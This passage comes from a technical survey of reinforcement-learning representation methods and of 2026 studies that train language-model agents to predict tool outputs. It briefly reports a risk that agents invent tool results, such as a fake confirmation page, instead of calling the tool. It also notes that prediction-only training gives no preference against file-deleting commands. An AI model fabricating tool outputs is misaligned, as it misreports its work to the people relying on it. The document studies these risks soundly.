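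The same study tested successor features with ten ways of producing the features. Only features that vary slowly along the recorded movements, called Laplacian eigenfunctions, did well throughout, scoring 74%. Some natural choices failed completely. The position (x, y) fully describes an agent's state in a maze, but a weighted sum of x and y can only reward going as far as possible in some direction, so an agent with these two features can't learn to stop at a point in the middle.

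A comparison by Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, makes the ranking less certain. They re-implemented the main methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. They also tested a simplified version, one-step FB, which learns which states the policy that made the recordings visits, then improves on that policy once. The table gives average scores for six of their ten task groups, and scores are comparable only within a row.

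| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

One-step FB scored about 1.4 times as much as the original on average over the ten groups, with much of the gain coming from the quadruped. On the single cube, both versions scored far below HILP, a method that learns distances between states and goals. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a reward given only at one goal provides too little information for one-step FB.

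Zheng and colleagues trace the original method's trouble to its circular definition. F must predict the visits of a policy that is defined by F, so the target moves as F learns. The usual proof that Bellman updates converge relies on each update shrinking the largest error, and they show that the forward-backward update need not do so. This doesn't prove that training fails, but in an environment with three states and three actions, the error in the original method's predicted visits was still about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps, while one-step FB came within a ten-millionth of its own target. The original method's policies also still diverged from the optimal ones by about 0.01, which Zheng and colleagues consider high and take as a sign that the method had failed to find optimal policies.

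One-step FB gains stability by improving the recorded policy only once, so it can fall short on tasks that need several rounds of improvement. For example, the agent at D would fall short if its recordings always showed the wrong turn at A.

Both kinds of agent can use only what the recordings contain. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that zero-shot methods get worse when the data are scarce or lack variety, and that a more cautious version of the forward-backward method addresses this. The 13-task test also used only deterministic worlds. Because these methods still train one estimate towards another, they can accumulate bias over long tasks, as Q-learning does.

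### What d numbers leave out

Compressing every reward into d numbers loses information. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 10,000 in the example with 1,000 states and ten actions. With a smaller d, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. Touati and Ollivier had acknowledged that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

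A ring of states shows how this happens. Touati and colleagues point out that if the agent can move left or right around the ring, two features, the cosine and sine of the state's angle, are enough for reaching any single state, however many states the ring has. But if a task rewards two opposite points equally, their cosines and sines cancel, so z is zero and the agent has no preference between left and right in any state.

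In practice, a small dimension d tends to blur the reward. In a four-room maze with d = 25, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal. With about 100 dimensions, the method could navigate Ms. Pac-Man from screen images. Touati and Ollivier also suggest that when a real task arrives, the agent could start from the forward-backward values and train a correction on the task's rewards. The reward-free phase would then give learning from reward a head start rather than replace it.

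The linear structure also excludes some objectives. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers objectives that depend on the whole pattern of state visits, for which the best policy may have to choose actions at random. The original method can miss such a policy because it picks the single best action for each z, so the paper proposes a softer version.

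### Building the structure in, or training on many tasks

One commenter in the online discussion doubted that anyone should build successor-like structure into agents by hand. The commenter argued that designers should train a single network on a great many tasks, with a description of each task as part of its input, and that the network would then learn whatever is useful about successor representations without being designed to. The proposer of the Hope function agreed that agents must learn their representations, but replied that someone still has to choose the feedback they learn from.

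The two positions are closer than they sound, because forward-backward training already covers many tasks. Every random z stands for a reward, and the network learns a policy for each. The positions differ in how the tasks are chosen. Random z's spread the network's capacity over rewards that nobody will ask for, whereas a designer can concentrate on likely ones. HILP's lead on the cube tasks fits that account, because HILP specialises in reaching goals and those tasks are about reaching goals. Its specialisation would help less with a reward for walking smoothly.

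Even the forward-backward method benefits from prior knowledge of what the rewards will depend on. For Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave F the whole screen but B only the agent's position, so the networks had to predict where the agent would be, not the rest of the future screen. The method could still handle any reward that was a function of position. Touati and colleagues expect that for large problems "some form of prior seems unavoidable", and in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, the prior was the choice, made before training, of which parts of the future a reward could depend on.

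## Can predicting transitions simply be added to the reward objective?

Successor features and forward-backward representations replace the value function with something broader. Defenders of ordinary value learning think the critics have found a fault in one loss function, and that a much smaller change can fix it. Designers can add any differentiable loss to a deep agent's value loss, including one for predicting the next state. The replay buffer already holds that state, so the agent can learn to predict it without further interaction with the environment.

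Designers can add transition prediction to the reward objective in three ways. They can add a prediction loss to the value loss. They can train a dynamics model through the value loss, as in DeepMind's game-playing agent MuZero. Or they can send gradients through a dynamics model into the policy, as in Dreamer. The first changes an ordinary agent least, and researchers have tried it on robots, games and language models that call tools.

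### Two losses, one encoder

In the usual design, an encoder f turns the state s into a list of numbers z = f(s), called the code. Smaller networks called heads take the code as input. One head outputs Q-values, and another, g, also takes an action and predicts what comes next. The gradient of each loss passes back through its own head into the encoder, where the two gradients are added.

When an agent in the small world makes its first move, from A to B, all its value estimates are 0 and so is the reward. The value loss is therefore zero, and the encoder learns nothing from it. But the prediction head has not been trained on B, so its error is large and changes the encoder. In a task with rare rewards, most early steps are like this.

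The gradients can also conflict. If raising a weight would lower the value loss but increase the prediction loss, the larger gradient determines which way the weight moves. When the prediction gradient is larger, a small encoder may use its capacity for details of the next state that don't matter for choosing an action.

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it to 1990 work by Suddarth and Kergosien, who gave networks extra targets as "hints" and found that the networks learned faster and better. UNREAL, a DeepMind agent that Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2017, made auxiliary losses popular in reinforcement learning. It learned to predict upcoming rewards and to change the pixels in different parts of the screen as much as possible. The pixel task gave the shared layers something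 to learn from steps without reward, though it isn't the same as predicting the next state.

Later agents predicted transitions directly, with uneven results. *DeepMDP* (2019) added losses to an Atari agent for predicting the next encoded state and the reward, and found that the reward loss alone made performance drop sharply in Seaquest. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the gains from UNREAL's two tasks and from next-state prediction as substantial in some cases and marginal in others.

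### Predicting the next code

SPR, an Atari agent that Schwarzer and colleagues published in 2021, predicts its own codes several steps ahead instead of future screens. This is latent self-prediction. In its simplest form, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted code and the code of the state that actually came next:

L(self-prediction) = ‖g(f(s), a) − f(s′)‖²

The agent no longer has to predict every pixel, because the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. But the encoder now produces the target as well as the input, so the loss can fall without better predictions. If the encoder gives every state the same code, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero, a failure called collapse. Halving every code is a milder version, which with a linear g cuts the loss to a quarter without improving any prediction. Value learning bootstraps too, but its targets include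 rewards, so a constant value can't fit them whenever rewards differ.

The standard remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the target f(s′) as a constant so that the gradient flows only through the prediction. Many agents compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, as deep Q-learning does for values.

It isn't obvious why this should be enough, since the constant code still gives zero loss. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, prove that training can't reach it under some simplifying assumptions, extending earlier work by Tang and colleagues. Ignoring actions, the argument goes like this:

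1. Write the codes as a table Φ, with a row for each state and a column for each number in the code. Assume that the encoder and g are linear, and that g always fits the current codes as well as it can.
2. A least-squares fit leaves errors that are perpendicular to every column of Φ.
3. With the target fixed, the gradient changes each column only by combinations of those errors, so each change is perpendicular to all the columns.
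4. In the limit of small steps, such changes rotate the columns without altering their lengths or the angles between them. Columns that start out independent stay independent, and the codes can't all become the same.

If the gradient also flows into the target, step 3 fails. The proof covers self-prediction without a value loss, so Ni and colleagues also measured collapse in neural networks trained on both losses. They gave simulated robots a 50-number code and estimated its rank, roughly how many of the 50 numbers vary independently. When gradients flowed into the target, the rank fell sharply and the agents earned less reward. The drop was worse in tasks with more inputs. A stop-gradient on the target largely prevented the drop.

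On 20 grid-world tasks with rare rewards, representations kept their rank only when the slowly updated copy was used. They lost some rank with a plain stop-gradient, and also in a Q-learning agent with no added loss. This fits the critics' complaint that rewards provide too little signal, because a value loss does little to keep different states apart when there is hardly any reward.

Ni and colleagues also prove that an agent with exact optimal values and an exact latent dynamics model doesn't need a separate reward predictor. It can recover the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation:

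R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ max Q(z′, b)

In the small world before the agent found G, this gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for the move from D to A, and 1 for the move from B to C, which ends the trip. An agent trained on both losses could therefore have a full model of its task, with the rewards implicit in the values, although real networks only approximate this.

### When the added loss helps and when it hurts

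Ni and colleagues tested how much of a model-based agent's success comes from its features. The agent, ALM(3), learns a reward model and a latent dynamics model, and uses three-step imagined rollouts to improve its policy. They removed the reward model and the rollouts, leaving an ordinary value learner with a self-prediction loss. After 500,000 steps, this simpler agent matched or beat ALM(3) on three of four simulated walking tasks, and clearly beat the same value learner without the loss. ALM(3) did better on the fourth task, a humanoid, probably because its policy learns from gradients through the dynamics model.

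The best thing to predict depends on the task. When Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 inputs of pure noise to the walking tasks, agents that predicted the whole next observation got worse much faster than agents that predicted codes. The plain value learner did even worse than the observation predictors, although it had no need to predict the noise. Predicting observations worked best on the grid worlds, which are noise-free and deterministic. Ni and colleagues recommend predicting codes for noisy tasks and observations for tasks with rare rewards.

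Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, found that it also matters which losses train the encoder. They trained agents on five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per setting. When both the value loss and the prediction loss trained the encoder, self-prediction beat observation prediction in three of the games, and neither did worse than plain Q-learning. When only the prediction loss trained the encoder, observation prediction was clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn anything useful in several games.

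Voelcker and colleagues' linear theory explains much of this. If the code has room for only k features, observation prediction learns the k strongest patterns in the transitions, which is the best choice when the reward could be anything. But if the reward depends on a weaker pattern, adding the value loss can't fully correct the features, because the two losses compete for the same k places. Self-prediction and the value loss can share a solution with no value error, although the paper doesn't prove that training finds it.

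Results in the games didn't always match the theory. In Seaquest, which has the rarest rewards of the five games, observation prediction worked much better alone than alongside the value loss. When Voelcker and colleagues added two copies of another game, played at random, to the screen, no loss had a clear advantage and several agents learned nothing.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a self-prediction loss to an agent that learns only from its latest experience. The loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The paper suggests that it helps the network retain information when the reward isn't informative, and advises engineers to test it on their own task. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines both kinds of prediction. It analyses three tasks chosen because the combination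 beat either kind alone, so they don't show how often this happens.

The benefit of adding a prediction loss may also depend on network size. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* finds that prediction losses improve and stabilise learning, particularly when the network has limited resources.

### MR.Q

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of the idea that prediction helps mainly through the features it produces. Its agent, MR.Q, learns features by predicting transitions and rewards, and trains an ordinary value function on those features. MR.Q does not plan or train on imagined rollouts.

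The design starts from a result about linear values. Suppose z is now the code of a state and an action together, and Q = z · w for some weights w. Temporal-difference learning is one way to find w. The other is to fit two linear models, with weights w_r that predict the reward from z and a matrix W that predicts the next z, and then add up the discounted predicted rewards:

w = w_r + γ W w_r + γ² W² w_r + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ w_r

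This has the same form as the successor representation. Fujimoto and colleagues, following earlier work by Parr and colleagues, show that both methods give the same w. They also prove that the value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest combined error in predicting the reward and the next code, where the code error is scaled by the largest weight in w. Features that make rewards and next codes easy to predict are therefore good for estimating values.

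The practical version works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the state into a code of 512 numbers, and a second network combines this with the action.
2. From the result, a linear layer predicts the reward, the next state's code and whether the episode ends. The agent feeds the predicted code back in, together with the next recorded action, for five steps.
3. The encoder learns from the sum of the prediction errors over those five steps.
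4. Two value networks and a policy network read the codes and learn from three-step targets. Their gradients stop before they reach the encoder.

The encoder's loss is

L(encoder) = Σ [0.1 L(reward) + L(next code) + 0.1 L(end)]

MR.Q trains one part of the agent with a prediction loss and another with the value loss, rather than adding the two losses. Voelcker and colleagues saw self-prediction fail when it was the only loss training the encoder. MR.Q's reward loss probably helps prevent this failure by training the encoder to separate states that lead to different rewards.

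Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments, using the same settings for all of them. They compared it with DreamerV3, with TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned latent dynamics model, and with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. The table gives average scores over ten runs. The last column gives the estimated score of a version of MR.Q whose encoder learned only from the value loss, based on the average drop in score over five runs.

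| Benchmark | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | PPO | MR.Q without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Gym walking tasks (TD3 = 1) | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 28 control tasks, joint readings (maximum 1,000) | 835 | 530 | 783 | 254 | 645 |
| 28 control tasks, camera images (maximum 1,000) | 602 | 463 | 492 | 110 | 532 |
| 57 Atari games (human = 1) | 2.54 | 3.74 | not tested | −0.09 | not comparable |

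MR.Q beat all three on the control tasks but lost to DreamerV3 on Atari, where DreamerV3's network was 40 times larger. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward is hard to find, MR.Q scored 50 and DreamerV3 scored 1,310. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that MR.Q isn't equipped for hard exploration.

The last column shows how much the prediction losses contributed. On the walking tasks, MR.Q without them scored below TD3, the plain value learner it builds on, so they account for all of its lead. On tasks with camera images, they account for about three quarters of MR.Q's lead over DrQ-v2, the best plain value learner, which scored 510. On Atari, removing them lowered the score by 0.78 after a million steps. These results support the critics' claim that reward alone gives the encoder too little to learn from. They also support the defenders, because adding loss terms was enough to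 make up for this.

Performance depends heavily on the details of those terms. When Fujimoto and colleagues let gradients flow into the target code, the score on the humanoid walking task fell from about 10,200 to about 300. When they followed the linear theory exactly, with linear values and no protected target, the agent learned almost nothing on any benchmark. Replacing the reward loss with squared error made little difference on the walking tasks but lowered the Atari score by 0.79.

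Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the features may be the most valuable part of model-based learning, and that more complex tasks may be needed to show a reliable benefit from planning. They didn't change the reward after training. If the reward changed, MR.Q's value networks would have to learn again, because the agent never uses its predictions to choose an action.

### More tasks instead of more losses

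Designers can also enrich the signal by training on many rewards at once. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) does this with BRC, a value learner that has no dynamics loss. BRC was tested on 283 tasks from five benchmarks, including humanoid control, robot hands and Atari. A single network handles all the tasks in a benchmark and receives a learned list of numbers that identifies the current one. BRC treats value prediction as classification, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate the gradients.

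On 20 humanoid tasks, the shared agent needed about half as much experience and a fortieth as many gradient updates as the best single-task agents. Most of BRC's gain came from enlarging the value network. Performance stopped improving at about 64 million weights when the agent trained on one task, but kept improving beyond 250 million when it trained on many.

What BRC learned also carried over to new tasks. After training on 85 shapes, a robot hand could handle 29 new ones with over 90% success. Its network's weights stayed frozen, and it used 300 transitions to choose the best of its existing task descriptions. On other benchmarks, starting from the trained weights worked better than giving a fresh agent the old data. So values learned from many related tasks can help with a new reward, although these tests don't include a reward that contradicts the old ones.

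Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reach a different conclusion about prediction. They scaled MR.Q up to many control tasks, and it beat a recent world-model agent while using no planning and much less computation. Removing the prediction losses greatly reduced its performance. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because this result shows that MR.Q, which was designed around prediction, depends on it, while BRC shows that a large value network with other stabilising features can do well without it.

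BRC's advantage shrank when it couldn't collect its own data. Nauman and colleagues trained it on recordings of 80 tasks, with six million expert transitions per task, and added an imitation loss. It performed slightly worse than TD-MPC2, which suggests that a dynamics model may be easier to learn from fixed recordings than a value function is.

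## Should language-model agents be trained to predict what their tools return?

The prediction losses in the previous section trained agents for games and simulated robots, and they usually needed an extra prediction head. A language-model agent doesn't need one, because its next state arrives as text and its network already predicts text, but engineers who train such agents with reinforcement learning usually leave tool outputs out of the loss. In 2026 several research groups included them, and their models generally solved more tasks as a result. The gains depended on how heavily the trainers weighted prediction and on which outputs the model had to predict.

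### How a tool user learns from reward

A terminal agent is a language model that works by typing commands into a computer. Training one goes like this:

1. The model reads the task and writes some reasoning and a command.
2. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the command and adds its output to the transcript.
3. The model reads the longer transcript and writes its next command, and so on until it declares the task finished or runs out of turns.
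4. Automatic tests check the result and give a reward of 1 or 0.

One complete attempt is a rollout. Unlike the imagined rollouts of earlier sections, it takes place in the real environment.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. Each rollout with reward r gets an advantage:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

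If 2 of 16 rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successes get an advantage of about 2.6 and the failures get −0.38. Apart from averaging and a limit on the size of each update, the loss is

L(GRPO) = −Σ A log p(token)

where the sum covers the tokens (short pieces of text) that the model wrote. Lowering this loss makes everything the model wrote in a successful rollout more likely, and everything it wrote in a failed one less likely.

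GRPO has no value function, so it can't build up bias as Q-learning does. But it gives every command in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not the command helped. If all 16 rollouts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens to 44% of groups for a task that the model solves once in 20 attempts.

### What the mask removes

A mask marks which tokens count toward the GRPO loss, and it leaves out tool outputs. The model still reads the outputs, and they affect its later commands, but the loss doesn't train it to predict them.

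A tool call is a transition in which the state is the transcript so far, the action is the command, and the next state is the transcript with the output added. Suppose an agent runs a script, gets an error about a missing file, and later fails the task. GRPO makes all its commands slightly less likely, including the one that revealed the problem. Because the mask excludes tool outputs from the loss, the agent isn't trained to predict that this command produces this error, as a dynamics model would be.

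One reason for the mask is that an advantage measures how good the model's choices were, and the model didn't choose the tool's output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, also warns that in supervised training on recorded agent transcripts, a model that learns to predict tool outputs may start inventing them instead of calling the tool. For example, a web agent might make up a confirmation page while its training loss keeps falling smoothly.

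The harness limits this danger by stopping the model after each command and inserting the real output. But it can't prevent the model from imagining a result in its reasoning and skipping the call.

### ECHO

In May 2026, researchers at Microsoft removed part of the mask. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, train terminal agents on the sum of two losses:

L = L(GRPO) + λ L(Env)

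L(Env) = −(1/n) Σ log p(output token)

Here n is the number of output tokens in the rollout. The second loss is the one used to pretrain language models, applied to what the terminal printed. It gives the model thousands of targets per rollout, even when the rollout fails.

The extra loss adds almost no computation. GRPO already runs the network over the whole transcript to compute the probability of each command, and this pass produces next-token probabilities at every position. GRPO uses them only for the tokens the model generated, while ECHO also uses them for the terminal's output, so ECHO needs no second forward pass or extra rollouts. Each position depends only on earlier text, so an output can't affect the probability of the command that produced it.

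Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) describes the same change in terms of advantage. Masking amounts to giving every tool token an advantage of zero, and ECHO replaces that zero with a small positive constant.

Shrivastava and colleagues left one kind of text masked, the warnings that the harness prints when a command is badly formatted. The model memorised these within about 60 training steps.

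Of seven values tested between 0.001 and 0.2 for λ, the weight on the prediction loss, 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. Below that range, the prediction loss was too weak to shape the model reliably. At 0.1, task performance levelled off or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse into useless rollouts whose outputs were easy to predict.

This collapse differs from the one in latent self-prediction, because ECHO's targets are recorded text that the model can't change. The loss also doesn't directly reward dull commands, since it treats the commands as given. But the same weights write the commands, so training them too strongly to predict can make the commands worse.

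### Pass rates and what they can bear

Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 8,770 terminal tasks, such as processing data and configuring systems. Two were the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion weights. The third was a copy of Qwen3-8B already trained on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

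| Starting model | Test | Before training | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 held-out tasks | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 100 held-out tasks | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 held-out tasks | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

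The paper's main result is that ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's score for two of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of 89 harder tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, and Qwen3-8B succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts with ECHO and 12 with GRPO. The paper gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for these scores, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 2.5 points could be partly luck. The 14B model's gain is harder to attribute to luck, and so are the gains of 5 to 10 points on the held-out tasks.

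On the held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B trained with ECHO and no demonstrations matched the model trained on demonstrations and then with GRPO. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it closed half the gap to that model. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach both how terminals respond, which a model can learn from its own commands, and strategy, which is harder to learn that way.

ECHO trained the smaller models faster than GRPO did. On three test sets combined, Qwen3-8B passed GRPO's best score after 240 steps with ECHO, while GRPO took 460 steps to reach it. With demonstrations, ECHO took 260 steps and GRPO took 400. The 14B model took 380 steps with either method, but its final score was higher with ECHO.

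To test whether the models had learned how terminals behave, Shrivastava and colleagues gave them 2,168 transcripts produced by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and measured how well they predicted each token of terminal output. On the held-out tasks, the 14B model's average loss fell from 0.24 before training to 0.07 after ECHO, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 79% to 93%. On two less familiar sets of tasks, the loss fell by only about a fifth. GRPO alone barely changed any of these losses, though it made the models much better at solving tasks.

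### Overfitting and mixed transfer

Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested the same method in two other settings. In one, models wrote programs in Forth, a programming language they knew little about. They could submit code, run it and look up documentation, but they never saw the tests that decided the reward. In the other, models answered questions by searching the web.

The best weight depended on the setup. With GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, a weight of 0.05 made Forth test scores collapse after about 50 steps. At 0.005, the model scored higher on the Forth tests than one trained on reward alone for most of the run, while making fewer mistakes when submitting code. After about 500 steps, its Forth score suddenly dropped. By then it had seen each of the 419 training problems almost ten times, so Prime Intellect suspects overfitting, though it can't rule out a random crash.

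Overfitting came sooner on web research. The prediction-trained model's test score fell sharply after about one pass through the questions, even as its training reward rose faster. A model can memorise a web page, but for Forth programs, learning the rules that determine the output is more efficient than memorising it. When Qwen3-4B learned to predict only the outputs of code, it showed no overfitting after more than 38 passes.

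Prime Intellect also checked whether training on Forth helped Qwen3-4B elsewhere. The table compares prediction plus reward with reward alone.

| Test | 500 steps, up to 200 turns | 1,000 steps, up to 200 turns | 1,000 steps, up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder Forth problems | Better | Better, except in a run that collapsed | Neither generalised |
| Web research | Better | Worse | Level by the end |
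| Tasks with many tools | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Wordle, a word puzzle | Better | Better | Better |

Much of this variation follows the models' habits. In the 500-step runs, prediction-trained models looked up documentation more often, a habit that carries over to web research but not to tasks that need several kinds of tool. I don't think these results establish a general law of transfer.

The lookups are also relevant to the warning about invented outputs. They rose before they fell, whereas they should have fallen from the start if the models had been replacing the tool with their own guesses. The later fall could mean that the models had learned the language or that they had begun to guess. The models that predicted only code outputs still did better on harder Forth problems when they had enough turns, which suggests that they had learned the language.

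### Predicting the useful part

Terminal output is fairly regular, but other tools return a lot of noise. A shopping site's search results contain random product codes, which nobody could predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes PaW, a method that limits the influence of such tokens.

If the model gives the correct token probability p, the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, pushes on the network's score for that token with strength 1 − p. PaW instead uses the loss 1 − p, which pushes with strength p(1 − p). For a product code with p = 0.01, the strength is 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.01 under PaW's loss. PaW also ignores any token whose probability is already above 0.2, to discourage memorising. It trains only on the outputs that follow the model's less certain actions, and gives prediction less weight on tasks the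 model already does well.

Lu and colleagues tested PaW with a 1.5-billion-weight model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The scores are success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with the usual cross-entropy loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |
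| PaW with outputs matched to the wrong actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with random tokens as targets | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The last two rows show that most of the gain came from learning which action leads to which output. If any dense training signal were enough, mismatched outputs would have helped nearly as much as real ones, but they gave little or no benefit.

The cross-entropy row is weaker evidence against ECHO because its shortfall is within the spread between GRPO runs, which was more than four points. PaW's weight on prediction also starts near 1 when a model rarely succeeds, and ECHO got worse with weights above 0.05.

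PaW helped most where reward gave almost no signal. On WebShop, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 4.0% with GRPO alone and 62.2% with PaW. Learning to predict the site's responses led the model to its first successes, after which it could learn from the reward. The gains were much smaller for agents that answer questions with a search engine, about one point with GRPO. PaW added only about 2% to the time per training step.

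Selecting what to predict within each output may help further. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits search results into sentences and scores each one by how likely the model's actual next response would have been if it had seen only that sentence. The model learns to predict only the sentences that score well above average. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures correlation, so a high-scoring sentence may not have caused the response.

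On questions that require combining several facts, an 8-billion-weight model reached 35.8% accuracy with GRPO, 38.2% with ECHO, which predicts everything, and 40.5% with selective prediction. A 1.7-billion-weight model reached 18.9%, 17.7% and 22.1%. Across the five models trained with GRPO, predicting everything lowered accuracy on these questions for the two models under 2 billion weights and raised it for the three larger ones. Small models may lack the capacity to learn both the task and everything their tools return.

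*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to predict its own next several actions instead of tool outputs, using only successful rollouts. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, this method needed as little as half the experience that GRPO did, and was up to 1.9 times as efficient as ECHO. Actions are short and bear directly on the task, while a web page is long and shows only one step ahead. But the model learns nothing extra from failures, and it learns a plan rather than how its environment works.

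### A second model as the environment

Trainers can also have a separate model learn the dynamics. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that reads an agent's command and predicts what the tool would return, for terminals, web searches, phone apps and other settings. Wolfe's guide to this research, *Agentic World Models*, describes three stages of training. The model first learns to predict outputs from recorded transcripts and general knowledge. It then learns to reason before predicting, from 7,094 selected examples. Finally, it trains with reinforcement learning, where the reward comes mostly from another language model that grades its predictions and partly from programs that check exact facts.

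An agent can then practise against this model, as Dyna's agents practised on imagined steps. For web search, agents trained this way did as well as or better than agents trained with a real search engine. But the simulator has to be good, since agents didn't improve when an off-the-shelf model simulated the environment. The trainers also had to instruct the simulator to produce failures such as API errors. Factual accuracy remained the simulator's weakest point throughout its training, which is a concern for search because the agent's answer depends on the facts it finds.

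A separate model can also help during training and then be discarded. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* builds on PPO and uses a critic to score predicted results. It reports success rates of 87.5% on ALFWorld and 52.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for PPO. The finished agent keeps only the policy.

In an earlier test in the same paper, the agent chose among four candidate actions. It succeeded in 56.9% of games when it chose by majority vote, 66.4% when it chose by predicted results, and 70.4% when it chose by the real results. The world model was exactly right 99.7% of the time when an output followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the output revealed new objects. However skilled an agent is at prediction, it can't work out what is in an unopened cupboard if nothing it has seen determines the contents.

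### Prediction without reward

Predicting tool outputs might teach an agent enough that trainers don't need the reward. To test this, Shrivastava and colleagues took their best 8B model after 500 steps of ECHO, switched off the GRPO loss, and trained it for up to 100 more steps on prediction alone. The model still attempted tasks but got no feedback on whether it had succeeded. In three of the four runs, they kept only rollouts in which every command was correctly formatted.

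| Tasks | Rollouts used | Best change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks like those in training | All | +3.8 |
| Writing Python scripts | Correctly formatted only | +10.0 |
| 71 less familiar terminal tasks | Correctly formatted only | +5.2 |
| 100 harder terminal tasks | Correctly formatted only | −3.9 |

These are the best scores each run reached, so they probably overstate the typical gain. Shrivastava and colleagues think the Python tasks improved most because their errors and printed values often show what to change next. On the harder terminal tasks, much of what matters, such as the state of files and running programs, never appears on the screen. Without the filter, the model often wrote badly formatted commands and got stuck in unproductive loops on unfamiliar tasks, and the prediction loss then trained it to model its own failures.

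According to Wolfe, *Qwen-AgentWorld* found that training an existing language model to simulate environments improved its scores as an agent on several benchmarks, without further agent training.

Prime Intellect got the opposite result in short early runs with Qwen3-4B. Training on prediction alone made the model better at predicting Wikipedia text but clearly worse at its tasks. Prime Intellect suggests the model may have been too small, and recommends never setting the reward loss to zero.

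Differences in model size or prior training may explain the disagreement. The model in the Microsoft runs had already spent 500 steps learning which outcomes earn a reward, so better prediction could improve skills it already had. Training on prediction alone gives a model no reason to prefer a command that passes the tests over one that deletes the files, if it can predict both results equally well. The terminal agents trained only on reward learned to solve more tasks, but their predictions barely changed.

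The evidence therefore supports adding prediction to reward training, but gives little support for replacing reward with prediction. None of these studies compares prediction alone with reward alone over a full-length run from the same starting model. Prime Intellect suggests using both losses for the first few hundred steps and then reward alone, which might keep the early gains and avoid the overfitting. It has not reported a test of that schedule.

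## Must the model predict the world, or only what bears on reward?

Some of the language-model agents in the previous section did better when they learned to predict only part of what their tools returned. Designers of dynamics models must also choose whether to predict everything in the next state, everything predictable, or only what affects reward. DeepMind's MuZero predicts only what affects reward. Its dynamics model learns entirely from the reward objective, so defenders of that objective can say that an agent gets a model without a separate prediction loss.

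### Better predictions, worse plans

Suppose the agent at A in the small world sees through a camera. One number in the next image, +1 or −1, shows whether the agent is in B or E. Another shows the brightness of the sky through a window, which has a standard deviation of 10 and can be predicted from the previous image. The model is so small that it can predict only one of the two numbers and must guess the average, 0, for the other.

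| The model predicts | Squared error on the room | Squared error on the sky | Total | What a planner sees at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky | 1 | 0 | 1 | B and E look the same |
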